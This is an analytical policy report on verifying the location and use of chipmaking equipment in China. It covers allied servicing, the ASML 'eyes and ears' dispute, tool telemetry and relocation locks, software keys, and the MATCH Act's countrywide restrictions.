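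BIS eased the limits in October 2023 for individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, but the American companies themselves remained subject to them. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that the restriction had led all US companies to stop on-site and virtual maintenance at China's advanced fabs. Applied Materials expected to lose $400 million of revenue in fiscal 2025 because it could no longer service some Chinese customers, according to TrendForce's *ASML Moves Ahead with New Beijing Repair Hub in 2025* (2025).

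Since the withdrawal, American suppliers' engineers no longer enter the advanced buildings that an owner would be most likely to move a tool into. They can still visit many mature fabs, where they might find that a tool has gone. The owner could reply that it had sold the tool, scrapped it or put it in storage. To disprove this, someone would have to find the tool in an advanced building.

### Allied servicing in late 2026

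McGuire testified that allied firms still had engineers on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including some belonging to SMIC and Huawei, and that allied governments largely did not restrict servicing there. He did not list the fabs or say how many engineers each firm had in them.

The United States had been pressing the Netherlands to stop this work since at least April 2024, when Lim (2024) described the effort in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*. That August, van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch would give in. ASML's licences to maintain and supply spare parts for its best immersion scanners in China would reportedly lapse at the end of the year.

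Even if some licences lapsed, servicing did not stop altogether. In March 2025 ASML was planning to open a repair centre in Beijing to save time and money on spare parts. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML may still provide basic maintenance, but not upgrades that improve a machine's performance beyond narrow limits. According to Huxiu, the Netherlands still had no general ban on servicing Chinese fabs in November 2026, although it required export licences for EUV machines and some DUV models.

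ASML's engineers can still lawfully work in Chinese fabs, within limits that depend on the machine and the job. This may not last, because a US bill, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold in China. Congress had not passed the bill by 26 November, and the Dutch government opposes it (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). There is less public information about Japanese toolmakers, beyond McGuire's general statement about allied firms.

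### The "eyes and ears" claim

A Dutch book about ASML, published in 2025, describes an American attempt to stop the company from servicing machines already in China, according to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*. ASML's chief executive allegedly proposed that the company keep servicing them and have its engineers report to Washington on developments at the Chinese customers. The book quotes a senior US official as saying, "ASML could be Washington's eyes and ears in China."

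ASML denies this in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), which calls any reference to such an offer to a government "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". ASML also denies knowingly breaking an agreement with any government, apparently in answer to the book's claim that the company had broken an informal deal to limit DUV sales to China. It says it told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate.

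No public document seems to settle whether ASML offered to have its engineers report to Washington on Chinese fabs. The phrase "eyes and ears" comes from an American official, who might have turned a general remark about the value of access into an offer to report. But ASML would have good reason to deny a real offer, since no Chinese chipmaker wants an informant in its fab. Even a real offer would not show that ASML's engineers have ever reported to Washington.

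### Is the view worth the help?

ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, publicly defends servicing in China on different grounds. He told a forum in November 2026, in front of a US under secretary of state, that the machines would not stop if ASML's engineers left, because other technicians would soon take over. iFeng's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that ASML would no longer know how its machines were running. In iFeng's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), Fouquet compares export controls to leaving someone in a desert, and says that person will work harder to grow a garden if you cut off their food as well.

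McGuire, by contrast, thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. He expects China's existing advanced production to deteriorate if allied servicing ends, but thinks that with servicing it may continue at 7 nanometres for the foreseeable future.

McGuire and ASML both have a stake in the argument. McGuire was arguing for tighter controls, and ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales under the MATCH Act, which covers new machines as well as servicing, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

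The independent upgrades partly support Fouquet, because they show that people outside ASML can replace important parts of a scanner. But they took place while ASML was still allowed to do basic maintenance, so they do not show that the same people could keep hundreds of scanners working for years without ASML's parts, software and advice.

The withdrawal of American engineers is another imperfect test of whether Chinese fabs can keep running without foreign engineers. Less than a year later, in 2023, Huawei released a phone with a chip that SMIC had made on its 7-nanometre process, so the withdrawal had evidently not stopped production. But SMIC still had engineers from US-allied countries, and the etchers and deposition tools that the Americans had serviced may be easier to maintain than scanners.

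Suppose, as before, that about 16 immersion scanners working 90 percent of the time can support 50,000 advanced wafers a month. If the loss of ASML's engineers cut the scanners' working time to 60 percent, output would fall to roughly 33,000, and the United States would have a strong reason to give up whatever it might learn from ASML's access. If independent repairers could keep the scanners working 85 percent of the time, output would be roughly 47,000, and the United States would give up that access for a fall of only about 6 percent.

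It is unclear how much the United States now learns from this access. ASML's engineers collect information for ASML, and there is no public sign that the company routinely tells the US or Dutch government where its DUV scanners are. Unless it does, or would if asked, allied servicing keeps the advanced lines running while giving officials little information.

The balance also differs by building, and the case for keeping engineers is much stronger in mature fabs than in known advanced ones. In a mature fab, servicing supports production that the rules allow, and an engineer who returns every few weeks could notice that a tool was missing. In a known advanced fab, officials already know what the building is for, and every repair helps it make restricted chips. An engineer there could still provide valuable evidence by identifying a tool that belonged in the building next door.

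### Whom the engineers answer to

A reporting scheme would put engineers in an awkward position. The toolmaker pays them, but they need the fab's cooperation to do their work, and some spend years alongside the same customer's staff. If the fab's managers believed that everything an engineer saw would reach Washington, they would show the engineer less or call someone else, so requiring too much reporting could destroy the access the scheme depends on.

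A narrower scheme might be workable. The service contract could state openly that the toolmaker will record each tool's serial number and building at every visit, and will give these records to its own government on request. The fab's recipes and customer lists would stay private, and officials would learn where each tool is but almost nothing about how it is used. Some owners would refuse, which would be worth knowing, though an owner might refuse only because the Chinese government objected.

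The legal risk would fall mainly on employees in China. The Chinese legislature widened the Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to cover supplying foreign organisations with documents or data related to "national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define precisely. Under the Criminal Law, someone who unlawfully provides state secrets or intelligence to an organisation abroad can face five to ten years in prison, or life in especially serious cases. A court might decide that these laws cover the location of equipment at a leading chipmaker.

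Investigators in China could question a local engineer who had only filled in an ordinary service form, if the head office abroad later passed the form to a foreign government. The executives who made that decision would be out of reach. An engineer from the Netherlands or Japan would face similar risks while in China, but could more easily leave. These risks are a strong argument against asking individual engineers to watch their customers in secret. They also count against an open scheme unless the Chinese authorities have agreed to it, because a clause in a service contract would not protect an employee from prosecution.

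Independent repairers avoid most of these conflicts because they don't report to a toolmaker. They keep no records that BIS can easily obtain, and many may have no business in the United States for BIS to threaten. Every restriction on the toolmakers' own engineers sends more customers to these repairers. Their work can still leave evidence, since a toolmaker's engineer may later find a part that the toolmaker never supplied, but only if the owner calls the toolmaker again. An owner with something to hide would try to avoid making that call.

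## Location signals from the machines

Chipmaking tools contain computers that log the tools' activity. If a tool is connected to its maker, the maker can notice between engineers' visits that the tool has stopped sending data or is behaving unusually. ASML says it monitors its EUV machines this way, but it has never sold one to China. Much less is public about monitoring of the DUV scanners, etchers and deposition tools that Chinese fabs have.

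### What a tool can send

Several kinds of data could help to locate a tool, although toolmakers collect them mainly for maintenance and licensing.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | The tool is on and the maker can reach it | A repair or network fault also breaks the connection, and the owner can reconnect the tool in another building |
| Service log | Faults, replaced parts, shutdowns and set-up tests | A major repair can leave much the same record as a move |
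| Sensor data | Temperature, pressure, vibration and number of wafers processed | Without a motion or position sensor, these describe the tool's work and not its location |
| Software licence | Whether the tool has a valid licence and when it last renewed | The owner can enter a new code wherever the tool is |

The signals are more useful in combination. Suppose a scanner disconnects for three weeks, then reconnects with a record of many alignment tests but no replaced part. Its owner may well have moved it, though the maker still wouldn't know where.

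Chipmaking tools normally send their data to production software on the fab's own network, and the fab decides what to pass on to the toolmaker. ASML uses diagnostics to predict faults in its customers' machines, so some customers evidently share data with it. But ASML has said that it cannot access their proprietary data, the Taipei Times reported in 2024. Most repairs may not need a permanent connection. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, local teams resolve about 95 percent of service issues.

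No Chinese chipmaker appears to have published what data it lets toolmakers receive. A mature-node fab may connect its tools to get quick repairs, while an advanced fab may keep them offline and give engineers only selected logs, for fear of leaks or a remote shutdown. The kind of tool probably matters too. An EUV owner can hardly manage without ASML, a DUV owner has some alternatives, and an experienced fab can run an etcher for long periods without outside help.

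### The EUV dispute

US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick met ASML's leaders in April 2026. ASML later had to answer his concern that one of its EUV machines had reached China. It responded with a document for US officials, "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China", according to TechSpot, which cites a Bloomberg report. The allegation became public on 18 June, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026).

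The document accounts for all 340 machines, with 314 in use, 26 decommissioned and none in China. It also says that ASML automatically detects any interruption, abnormal behaviour or lost connection, and that customers cannot move a machine without ASML because the machines need specialised handling.

Several senior US officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped specialised transport equipment and other components for EUV systems to Chinese customers. They would not provide documents, saying the information was sensitive, and did not say they had proof of an EUV machine operating in China. ASML denies shipping an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one.

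ASML's monitoring could help show whether a whole machine is missing, but not whether parts have reached China, because a mirror or a transport frame has no network connection. Investigators would need shipping records from ASML, its suppliers and any resellers to trace parts. Some experts told The Economist that components could have reached China through such third parties, although many thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had.

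EUV parts found in a Chinese laboratory would not prove that somebody had diverted a complete machine. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) says that former ASML engineers reportedly helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype by studying older machines and their components. The prototype had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December 2025.

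The 26 decommissioned machines deserve the closest look because a machine that nobody is using presumably sends no signal, so ASML must rely on records of who stored, dismantled or scrapped it. If one of the 340 machines were missing, an inspector who checked 26 at random would have a 7.6 percent chance of noticing its absence, while one who checked all the decommissioned machines would be certain to notice if it belonged to that group.

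Size also makes a secret move less plausible. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in large cargo planes, and that some industry observers ridiculed the allegation. Size is a better argument against the theft of a working machine than against the gradual export of parts from a dismantled one.

The dispute seems to have faded without a public resolution. The Dutch trade minister went to Washington in late June to defend his government's enforcement, and on 2 July he told The Economist that the Netherlands was not then investigating the allegation. Some people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". On 29 July Gilli and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made supporting evidence public, and none appears to have emerged since.

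By October, ASML's finance chief was saying publicly that the MATCH Act would speed up China's work on competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

ASML has the stronger case on whole machines, because it gave figures officials could check, while its accusers withheld their evidence. But no outside body appears to have checked the 340 locations.

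### Would the assurances hold for DUV?

The table compares what ASML and others have said about EUV machines with the position of DUV scanners in China. The last two rows come from the Taipei Times report, which cited unnamed people.

| EUV machines | DUV scanners in China |
|---|---|
| ASML knows where every machine is | ASML knows where it delivered its own, but fabs can also buy used machines, and Nikon and Canon make DUV scanners too |
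| ASML detects lost connections | ASML does not appear to have made this claim publicly |
| Customers cannot move a machine without ASML | Doubtful, since independent engineers already install and calibrate major parts |
| Machines soon stop without ASML's spare parts | Disputed, and some fabs already get parts elsewhere |
| ASML can shut a machine down remotely | Reported only for EUV |

ASML may still know a good deal about the DUV scanners it services. According to iFeng, Fouquet argued that ending service would mean losing control over machines ASML had already sold. That implies ASML still has some influence over them, but it could come from engineers' visits and software support as much as from a live connection.

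Suppose all of the roughly 343 ASML immersion scanners in China were connected and each lost its connection once a month. ASML would see about 4,100 interruptions a year. If 1 percent lasted longer than two weeks, ASML would have about 41 a year that were long enough to suggest a scanner had been moved. It could ask the owner about each one and send an engineer if the answer was unconvincing. ASML could therefore handle the false alarms, but the method fails if an owner keeps its scanners offline all the time.

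ASML would also need to know which building each scanner was originally in, which it probably does for the ones its engineers installed. For etchers and deposition tools, investigators would have to combine signals from many makers' tools, some of which may send none.

### Machine tools that lock after a move

Makers of industrial machine tools, which cut and shape metal, already sell machines that stop working if someone moves them. Many of these machines can make weapons parts as well as civilian goods, so governments control their export.

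*For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, 2024) reproduces a notice for machines with a relocation detector, which prevents the machine from operating after a move or after vibration above a set limit. The owner should contact the maker's service office before moving the machine.

American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* describes the detectors that the toolmaker Mazak began installing on all its new machines. Any movement trips the detector, and the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak. The company wanted to prevent resale to countries and businesses barred by American and Japanese export law from buying its machines. Its US president recognised that the detectors might put some customers off.

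DMG MORI, another maker, fits machines with GPS devices. Before a machine can run, an employee responsible for export control must register the GPS position of its installation site, according to DMG MORI's *Export Control*. The company aims to prevent military use after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy.

A lock of this kind would have been useful in the McDonnell Douglas case, in which six machine tools went to Nanchang instead of Beijing. The buyer could still have moved them, but would have had to ask the maker for a code before using them.

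Japan's export paperwork reinforces the locks. According to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, buyers of some machines give assurances tied to commitments to Japan's trade ministry, and must consult the Japanese exporter before they resell or relocate a machine. US rules on in-country transfers are looser in this respect because they depend on a change of user or use, not on movement.

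No toolmaker appears to have announced a relocation lock on a chipmaking tool. The nearest equivalent is the remote shut-off on EUV machines, which ASML described to the Dutch government when they discussed a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The shut-off requires a decision by ASML and a connection to the machine, neither of which a relocation lock needs.

A motion sensor would be more useful than GPS for detecting whether a tool has been moved between neighbouring fabs. Satellite signals are weak inside a large steel and concrete building, and a rooftop antenna would give its own position rather than the tool's. A motion sensor could detect a move of any distance, though it would not reveal the destination.

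Locks are riskier in a fab than in a metalworking shop because downtime costs so much. If each of the 343 scanners had a lock that tripped by mistake once every five years, perhaps in a small earthquake or during maintenance, there would be about 69 stoppages a year. If each stoppage lasted a day, at €1,000 a minute, it would cost €1.44 million, and the yearly total would be nearly €100 million. A sensor that alerted the maker without stopping the scanner would avoid most of this cost, but the owner could ignore the maker's questions.

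### Software keys as a periodic check

A software key that expires is a milder version of a lock. Under the December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a key falls under the same export controls as the software it unlocks. A key that unlocks hardware is classified under the software category that corresponds to that hardware, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* explains.

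BIS called the change a clarification and gave the example of chip-design software. It did not present keys as a way to locate tools. The rule does not require keys to expire, or suppliers to find out where a tool is before renewing its key.

Requiring a new key also has little effect while a tool seems to be in the right place, because the key for an ordinary tool in a mature building will usually need no licence. If the supplier learns that the owner has moved the tool to an advanced building, the facility rule restricts the next key just as it restricts a spare part, but the supplier has to learn about the move some other way.

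Renewal would check a tool's location if the supplier asked for evidence of it each time. The evidence could be an engineer's report, a motion sensor reading, or at the very least a dated photograph of the serial number and its surroundings. A shorter key would leave less time to use a moved tool before the next check. If a move takes three weeks and starts on the day of a renewal, a 30-day key leaves nine days of use in the new building, while a one-year key leaves more than 11 months.

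An owner with a permanent licence has nothing to renew, and a supplier can't easily impose an expiring key on a machine it has already sold. An owner might also bypass the key. The American rule does not apply if a Dutch or Japanese company supplies a key for software outside US jurisdiction.

### Designing a location report for chipmaking tools

Nobody appears to have published a detailed design for location reporting on chipmaking tools, but the existing parts suggest one:

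1. When the toolmaker's engineer installs the tool, the engineer records its serial number and building and starts a sealed motion sensor with its own battery.
2. Once a month, the tool sends the maker a short message with its serial number, the date and whether the sensor has detected a move.
3. The maker sends a key for the next month if there has been no move. Otherwise it sends an engineer.

The owner might try to fake the message. If the sensor were a separate box, staff could unscrew it and leave it behind, so the maker would have to build it into a part that the tool can't run without. The message would also need a digital signature, made with a secret key inside the sensor, so that the owner couldn't forge one. These measures make cheating harder, but the owner has the machine to itself for months and may employ skilled engineers.

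Position is harder to prove than movement. A maker could try to estimate a tool's distance from a computer at a known location by timing a message's round trip between them. Moving the tool between two fabs 150 metres apart would add at most 300 metres to the round trip, which a signal in optical fibre covers in about 1.5 microseconds. Ordinary internet delays vary by much more than that, so the method might show that a tool was in the wrong region but not the wrong building. A radio beacon in the mature-node building could be more precise, provided the owner did not move the beacon as well.

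A dishonest owner could defeat the system more simply by disconnecting the tool from the network, unless the tool stops working when it loses contact with its maker. But then an honest owner would lose production whenever the network failed. A grace period of perhaps two weeks before the tool stops would cover most network faults without leaving time for much illegal production. An owner who refused any outside connection could enter codes by hand.

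Secrecy need not be a serious obstacle if tools report only their location. The monthly message contains no recipe, customer name or production figure. The toolmaker could tell officials only about tools that had moved or stopped reporting, so officials would not receive a map of every fab. But officials learn less about a tool's use when it reports less, and location reports would not catch an owner who brought advanced wafers to a tool that had never moved.

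The Chinese government may object even if the message contains very little. It recently gave itself the power to penalise foreign companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls, according to The Economist. A toolmaker that added trackers at the American government's request could be an obvious target. The risk might be lower if the tracker were standard in every country, as the detectors on Mazak's machines are.

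The largest practical problem is the equipment already in China. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion scanners a year, new machines with sensors would take nearly four years to match the number ASML has already supplied, which is 343. It would probably take longer, because ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall from a third in 2025 to about a fifth in 2026. Toolmakers could offer upgrades or faster repairs to owners who let them fit sensors to older machines, but the owners with the most to hide would be the least likely to accept.

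Customers could also choose a supplier that did not track its machines. iFeng reports that Nikon is already courting ASML's Chinese customers, and that a Chinese company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, began mass-producing an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips in 2026. Location reporting would therefore work best if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States required it together. Japan already has a precedent, since its machine-tool makers have persuaded many customers to buy machines that lock when they move.

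## Countrywide restrictions as an answer to weak verification

Location reporting would take years to reach most of the tools in China, and officials cannot count on getting inside the fabs in the meantime. Some analysts therefore want the United States to apply one rule to all Chinese fabs, because a customs officer can tell that a scanner is going to China even if nobody outside the plant can be sure which building it will end up in. This argument is fairly strong for immersion scanners and much weaker for ordinary tools. A countrywide rule would not solve the problem of machines of either kind that are already installed.

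### What the argument claims

Patel and colleagues want officials to treat fabs in China as "fungible", or interchangeable, and to assume that nobody can control how a tool is used once it is in the country. Their main reason is that a Chinese group can set up an unlisted company next to a listed fab faster than BIS can update its list. McGuire argues more modestly that countrywide controls are relatively easy to implement and leave "far fewer opportunities for diversion" than controls on named companies.

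McGuire would deny China every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, as well as the middle category of tools with both advanced and mature uses, which includes DUV scanners. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, would let Western companies keep selling tools that Chinese suppliers can easily replace. For the rest, they want officials to presume that an imported tool is for a restricted purpose until the buyer proves otherwise, and to repeat end-use checks regularly. Repeated checks make sense only if officials can control end use to some extent, so the Patel article supports a heavier burden of proof on buyers better than a total ban.

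### How well the premises hold

The premise that Chinese fabs are interchangeable is much better supported for fabs that share an owner or a site than for the whole country. An owner can move tools, send wafers to a neighbouring fab or convert a line, so two 300-millimetre fabs with the same owner can operate almost as a single fab. But a chipmaker has little reason to lend its scanners to a competitor in another province.

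An engineer or a visiting official can confirm that a scanner is still in its original building, so the claim that nobody can control end use is too strong for tools, though roughly right for wafers.

No published case involves a tool moved to a neighboring fab, but supporters of a countrywide rule can still argue that the possible harm justifies a ban. Whether it does depends on how often tools are diverted. At the rates used earlier, one immersion scanner could process about 3,200 advanced wafers a month at 30 passes each, or about 9,600 mature wafers at 10 passes each. The table shows how much mature production would be lost for each advanced wafer a ban prevented.

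| Share of scanners that owners would divert | Mature wafers lost per advanced wafer prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10 | 27 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 |

Someone who thinks that one advanced wafer for AI chips matters more than 27 wafers of ordinary chips should support the ban even if only a tenth of the scanners would be diverted. If only one in a hundred would be diverted, the ban is much harder to justify. Public evidence doesn't establish the diversion rate, so people who agree about everything else can reasonably disagree about the ban.

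McGuire's argument about enforcement is stronger. Immersion scanners are large, expensive and made by very few companies, so an exporting government could account for nearly all new ones. Parts are harder to control, as the independent upgrades at Chinese fabs show. Smaller tools are also harder to control because they have more makers and a busier second-hand market.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would turn part of this argument into law. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that it would shift controls from individual plants towards companies and their affiliates. Lawmakers hoped to stop five Chinese groups from buying equipment for older sites and later using it at more advanced ones.

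The bill has changed several times since April 2026. In the Office of Senator Ricketts's summary (2026), the original version barred the sale or servicing of "chokepoint" tools anywhere in China and covered every site run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Lawmakers soon narrowed it but kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion scanners, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026). The most detailed later text is an amendment to the House defence bill that Representative Baumgartner of Washington offered in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

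| | April, as introduced | June amendment | Reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools restricted countrywide | Chokepoint tools, such as immersion scanners | Tools on two existing control lists, certain other scanners, and anything else China cannot match | Equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron |
| Sites covered | All sites of five named groups | Advanced fabs, sites of certain named companies, and Chinese toolmakers | Not reported |
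| Servicing | Barred | Licence required | US permission required |
| Time for allies | 150 days | 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 | 150 days |

#### Tools and sites

Under the June text, US agencies would have to restrict any tool that China does not make in high volume with comparable capabilities. They would presumptively deny licences to send such a tool anywhere in China, except to existing fabs that remain foreign-owned. That exception would cover Samsung's Xi'an fab but not a new Samsung fab. The bill is much narrower than McGuire's 300-millimetre rule, since an ordinary cleaning tool that Chinese companies also make well could still go to an independent mature fab.

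At the covered sites, the restrictions extend to almost any item that US law can reach. The June text identifies the named companies by reference to an older defence law. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which analyses a version with the same structure, lists them as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The building a tool was going to would no longer matter for a new sale to SMIC.

In April, Huawei and Hua Hong were covered in full, but that no longer appears to be true. Their advanced fabs would still be covered, but a supplier would have to find out whether a particular fab was advanced. This leaves open the kind of case that most worries Patel and colleagues, in which an unlisted company linked to Huawei builds across the street from a listed fab.

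#### Deadlines and stockpiling

If allies did not adopt matching controls in time, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The June text would let the United States lift those controls from any ally that later matched them. The section would expire after five years.

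The deadline matters because Chinese fabs could keep buying until it passed. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion scanners a year, they would receive about 37 in 150 days, 59 in 240 days or 74 in 300 days. By the earlier estimate, 16 are enough for 50,000 advanced wafers a month. ASML probably could not raise production much at short notice, but it might deliver scanners to China earlier than planned.

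#### Status in early December 2026

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December, but it was close to being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's version would include it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it along with two bills on AI chips. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, and lawmakers expected to release the full package within days. The 150-day deadline and the softer rule on servicing come from press accounts of the negotiations, so the final text may differ.

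### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Toolmakers have a lot of revenue at stake. According to McGuire, the three leading American companies sold over $20 billion worth of tools to China in 2024, while ASML sold over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron sold over $5.5 billion.

Patel and colleagues reply that toolmakers did well in the two years after the first controls. Lam Research, for example, lost its largest Chinese memory customer and recovered within a year. But their article also attributes the industry's higher profit margins mainly to Chinese fabs buying heavily before the rules tightened. That is poor evidence that toolmakers would do well without Chinese sales. A better argument is that tools China can't buy may go to fabs elsewhere, as Applied Materials' finance chief suggested in 2023. This is more plausible when demand outside China is strong.

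The companies also warn that a ban would lead China to develop its own tools faster. Patel and colleagues think that Chinese suppliers will take over the easier kinds of tool whatever the West does, because the government subsidises them and presses fabs to buy from them. They add that sales of foreign tools to China help the Chinese suppliers, because fabs install domestic tools beside foreign ones and run the same experiments on both.

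Both effects are probably real, and which is larger depends on the tool. McGuire puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at only 14 percent in 2023, and estimates that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nanometres. That estimate may be quickly becoming outdated if, as iFeng reports, a Chinese company is already mass-producing a 28-nanometre immersion scanner. A production line needs more than a scanner, but China is closer to having a substitute than it was when McGuire testified.

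### Ordinary chips

A countrywide rule would also restrict fabs that make chips for cars and household appliances and have no connection to AI. McGuire's 300-millimetre proposal would affect most fabs at 90 nanometres and below. A ban limited to immersion scanners would do less damage, because many older chips can be made without them.

McGuire sees much of this damage as a benefit. He cites a projection that China's share of mature chip production will rise from 34 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2027, and he wants to slow that growth before other countries come to depend on Chinese chips. This is a separate argument about industrial competition, and it would apply even if officials could locate every tool in China. Anyone who supports countrywide controls only because verification is weak should prefer a shorter list of tools than he proposes.

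### Allies and Beijing

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington applying American rules to Dutch exports. Its trade minister told parliament that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, Quell reported. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that allies should agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

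A countrywide rule is easy to enforce because customs officers can stop a scanner at the border, but Dutch officers would have to stop ASML's machines. The United States could still press ASML, which needs American parts and customers. McGuire argues that extraterritorial controls have worked, since American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs after the rules of December 2024. But those rules exempted the Netherlands and Japan, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how ASML would behave if the Dutch government opposed the law.

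Patel and colleagues warn that if only American companies had to stop selling a tool that Tokyo Electron also makes, China would still get the tool and the American company would lose the sale. For such tools, the argument for a countrywide rule holds only if the other suppliers' governments join in or the United States can force those suppliers to comply.

In April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach, according to People's Daily Online, a state outlet. Patel and colleagues expected China to react severely to any rule that stopped its chip production from expanding. The obvious danger for verification is that China's commerce ministry would stop approving American end-use checks. Losing those checks would matter less to BIS if the tools it wanted to check were no longer sold to China, but it would still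 want to inspect AI chips and other goods there.

### Tools already in China

A ban on new scanners would leave Chinese fabs with the roughly 343 ASML immersion scanners they already have. If owners used a tenth of these for advanced chips, and had enough of the other tools, they could make over 100,000 advanced wafers a month. The ban would also give owners more reason to use their scanners this way, because advanced fabs that could not buy new scanners would place a higher value on those in neighbouring fabs.

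The June text would require a licence for in-country transfers of the restricted tools, with a presumption of denial. This would make the law clearer but would not help officials detect transfers.

Limits on servicing are the bill's main answer to this problem. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, thinks that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. If it is right, officials would have less need to know where those machines are. But ASML's engineers would no longer see the machines, and officials might also lose data from them. Patel and colleagues report that all advanced tools send some information back to the maker's support staff, although they question how much of it Chinese law lets American companies pass on.

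The change from a ban to a licence requirement could help verification. In the June text, servicing includes repairs, remote diagnosis and software updates, and the licence requirement covers restricted tools throughout China, except in the exempt foreign-owned fabs. BIS could therefore require suppliers, as a condition of a service licence, to report the tool's serial number and building at each visit. Over a year or two, these reports would produce something close to a register of the immersion scanners that ASML still services. However, the bill does not require such reports, and independent repairers and Chinese law would limit them as they would any other reporting by engineers.

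### Narrower rules

Three other approaches would restrict fewer sales than a countrywide ban.

| Rule | What officials would no longer need to know | What they would still miss | Tools already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List whole corporate groups | Which of a group's fabs receives a new tool | Friendly companies outside the group | The group loses American parts and service |
| Treat a campus as one facility | Which building on the site receives it | Wafers or tools sent to another site | The whole site loses American parts and service |
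| Sell only to fabs that accept inspection | Whether a refusal is innocent, since it ends sales either way | Wafers processed between visits | BIS can ask about old tools before approving new ones |

#### Whole corporate groups

McGuire wants BIS to list every parent and subsidiary of China's leading chipmakers and to apply the strictest licensing policy to all of them. He points out that some listed SMIC subsidiaries, including the one in Tianjin, still face a more lenient policy than their parent. Group-wide listing would work well where two SMIC fabs share a campus, because neither could receive a new American tool without a licence.

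Restricting a whole corporate group works less well when officials can't tell which companies belong to it. A rule based on ownership could miss Huawei's links to chipmakers that the city of Shenzhen owns, or catch every company the city has invested in. Patel and colleagues suggest updating the Entity List monthly and checking satellite images for new fabs beside listed ones. That would shorten the delay in listing new companies, but a new company could still buy tools before BIS noticed it.

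#### Whole campuses

A campus rule would extend BIS's present rule on connected buildings to every building on the same site as an advanced fab, or within a set distance of one. Suppliers could check most cases on a map before taking an order. The rule would cover a fab across the street even if its ownership was unclear.

An owner could respond by building its next mature fab ten kilometres away. This would still be an improvement, because it would rule out a wafer bridge. Vans could carry small quantities of wafers between the sites, but supplying an advanced line with the full output of several scanners would be much harder to organise and hide. The rule would also restrict some innocent companies, since chipmakers tend to cluster in the same industrial parks.

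#### Sales in exchange for inspection

BIS could require a licence for immersion scanners and other sensitive tools going to mature fabs, and grant it only if the fab accepted repeated visits. Patel and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that buyers should have to prove their purpose is permitted. The licence application would also provide the End-User Statement that China requires before a visit, which is missing when a tool needs no licence.

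The number of visits looks manageable if the list of tools is short. If 40 mature fabs had listed tools and officials visited each fab twice a year, they would make 80 visits, a little under half the 174 checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024. Each visit would take longer than an ordinary check because officials would need to examine production records.

China's commerce ministry might refuse to allow the inspections. The condition would then work as a ban, except that Beijing could end it by admitting the inspectors. The condition would also give a fab that wanted another scanner a reason to account for the ones it already had. BIS would lose that leverage if it banned the sales outright.
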